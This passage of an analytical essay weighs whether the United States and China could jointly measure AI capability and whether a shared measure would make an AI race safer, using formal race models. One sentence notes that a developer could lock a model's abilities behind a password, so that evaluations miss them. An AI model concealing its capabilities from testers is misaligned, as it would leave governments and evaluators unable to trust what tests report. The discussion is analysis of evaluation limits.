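A measure that American and Chinese officials both believed would need to meet several conditions, each of which runs into an obstacle.

The two sides would have to choose the tests jointly. If each picks half, it will pick the subjects in which it is strong, and the result will be close to a tie regardless of who leads. Vetoes have a similar flaw, because each side will strike out the tests on which it does worst, which are the ones that best reveal a gap. It might work better for each side to ask for the information it wants most, as Marshall thought the two sides could have done in 1958. An American worried about hacking would choose cyber tests, and a Chinese planner worried about autonomous weapons would choose others, though neither would get a ranking.

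Developers must not see the questions in advance, or they will train their models on them. A 2019 workshop summarised by Mishra and colleagues warned that work on a single dataset can overstate progress. But somebody has to write the questions and keep them secret, and CAISI, which does this for PortBench, belongs to one of the two competing governments. Running a test can also reveal the questions, because a developer can record any that an evaluator sends to a model on the developer's own servers. The developer could give the evaluator the model instead, but it would risk losing its most valuable secret. Barnett and Scher suggest building a very secure data centre for evaluations, but the two governments would have to agree on where to put it and who to let in.

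The obstacle is also unequal, because anyone can download most leading Chinese models and test them in private, while the best American models are closed. China could reasonably object, and American companies might agree, that joint testing would require more from those companies than they will ever give.

Comparing models under equal settings requires deciding what should be equal. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the harness matters, and budgets matter too. Suppose that in one attempt, an expensive model solves 60% of a set of tasks and a cheap one solves 20% at a tenth of the price. The expensive model wins if each gets one attempt, but the same money buys ten attempts from the cheap model. If those attempts are independent and a computer can check the answers, the cheap model solves 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of the tasks. The fairest solution may be to publish both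 results, along with one from each developer's preferred harness.

A comparison that covered only released models could miss the ones that matter most, since Anthropic's staff were using a model called Mythos Preview six weeks before any customer could. Secrecy is hardest to overcome with unreleased models, because a government may hide a strong one or refuse to have a weak one tested. Even with full access to a model, a test can't assure a suspicious rival that it has found everything the model can do. According to Barnett and Scher, a developer could lock some of a model's abilities behind a password, and nobody yet knows how to establish the most that a model can do.

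Finally, the evaluators should report results separately, with error ranges, instead of one total. The ranges would often be wide. On a test of 41 tasks, such as ExploitBench, a model that solves half of them has a 95% range of about 15 points either way, if each task is pass or fail. Reducing that to 3 points would take more than a thousand tasks. Politicians and newspapers would also combine the separate results using whatever weights they liked. Evaluators could make that harder by publishing the weight at which the ranking reverses, such as the 31% in Li and Yin's index.

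The official dialogue on AI that the United States and China began in 2026 would be an obvious place to discuss a shared measure of capability, but neither government seems to have proposed one there. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded by a group of governments in 2024, has come closer. Its members have run tests together, mainly to improve their methods, but China is not a member. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together, they removed the suspicion that one agency had made a mistake, but did little to reduce the suspicion that Western governments want Chinese models to look weak.

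### Would agreement be safer?

Suppose that the two sides overcame these obstacles and learned exactly where they stood. In *Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman give a reason to worry about that. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The team with the highest value of

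capability − safety

wins. Safety runs from 0 to 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore causes a catastrophe 30% of the time.

In a simple example, two laboratories each have a capability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and each thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, both choose the full safety level of 1. A laboratory that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but a win would be safe only 90% of the time, so its chance of winning safely would fall from 50% to 49%.

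Now suppose both laboratories know that the first leads by 0.3. If the leader takes full care, the follower can win by reducing its own safety to just under 0.7, which gives it nearly a 70% chance of a safe victory instead of none. The leader expects this and reduces its safety too, and the follower responds. They stop only when the follower's safety is zero and the leader's is 0.3. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of catastrophe.

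In general, when everyone knows the capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives these results for the two laboratories:

| What the laboratories know | Average chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

Less hostility between laboratories would lower the risk. If a laboratory valued a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own, a leader with a known lead of 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall from 70% to 40%.

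In the model, the smallest advantage in the final score guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager let an advantage raise the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They call a race more decisive if a small lead in performance makes a large difference to that chance, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information about capabilities leads rivals to compete harder and take more risks if it shows that they are close, but gives them less reason to do so if it shows that they are far apart.

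Whether a follower gains by cutting safety depends on how decisive the race is. Suppose a follower that takes full care has a 40% chance of winning, and any victory would be safe. In a very decisive race, giving up a tenth of its safety might raise its chance of winning to 60%. Its chance of a safe victory would then be 0.9 × 60%, or 54%, so the risk is worth taking. In a less decisive race, the same cut might raise its chance of winning only to 42%. Its chance of a safe victory would then be about 38%, so it does better to stay careful.

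For the United States and China, the effect of a shared measure therefore depends on what it shows and on which theory the two governments believe. News that they are nearly level would be most dangerous if both thought that the first to reach some threshold would win everything. It would be much less harmful if both expected a long contest over adoption, in which being a month late matters little. A shared measure can't remove disagreement over which theory is right, but the theory that governments believe affects whether removing the other sources of disagreement is wise.

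Both models leave out the possibility of a deal, which is where a shared measure could be most useful. In the example of the two laboratories, the first might think it leads by 0.8 while the second thinks it is ahead by 0.3. Each expects a chance of safe victory equal to its supposed lead, so the first won't accept a deal that gives it less than 80%, and the second won't accept less than 30%. Those demands add up to 110%, so no agreement can satisfy both. If a joint test then shows that the first really leads by 0.3, it can expect only 30% from racing and the second can expect nothing. Both would then gain from an agreement to take full care and let a coin decide who goes first.

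The same test result could therefore make a deal possible or, if the deal failed, make the race more dangerous. The two sides could reduce that danger by negotiating safety rules before running the tests, while neither is sure what the tests will show. But whichever side turned out to be ahead would then be tempted to leave the agreement, and a better measure can't prevent that.
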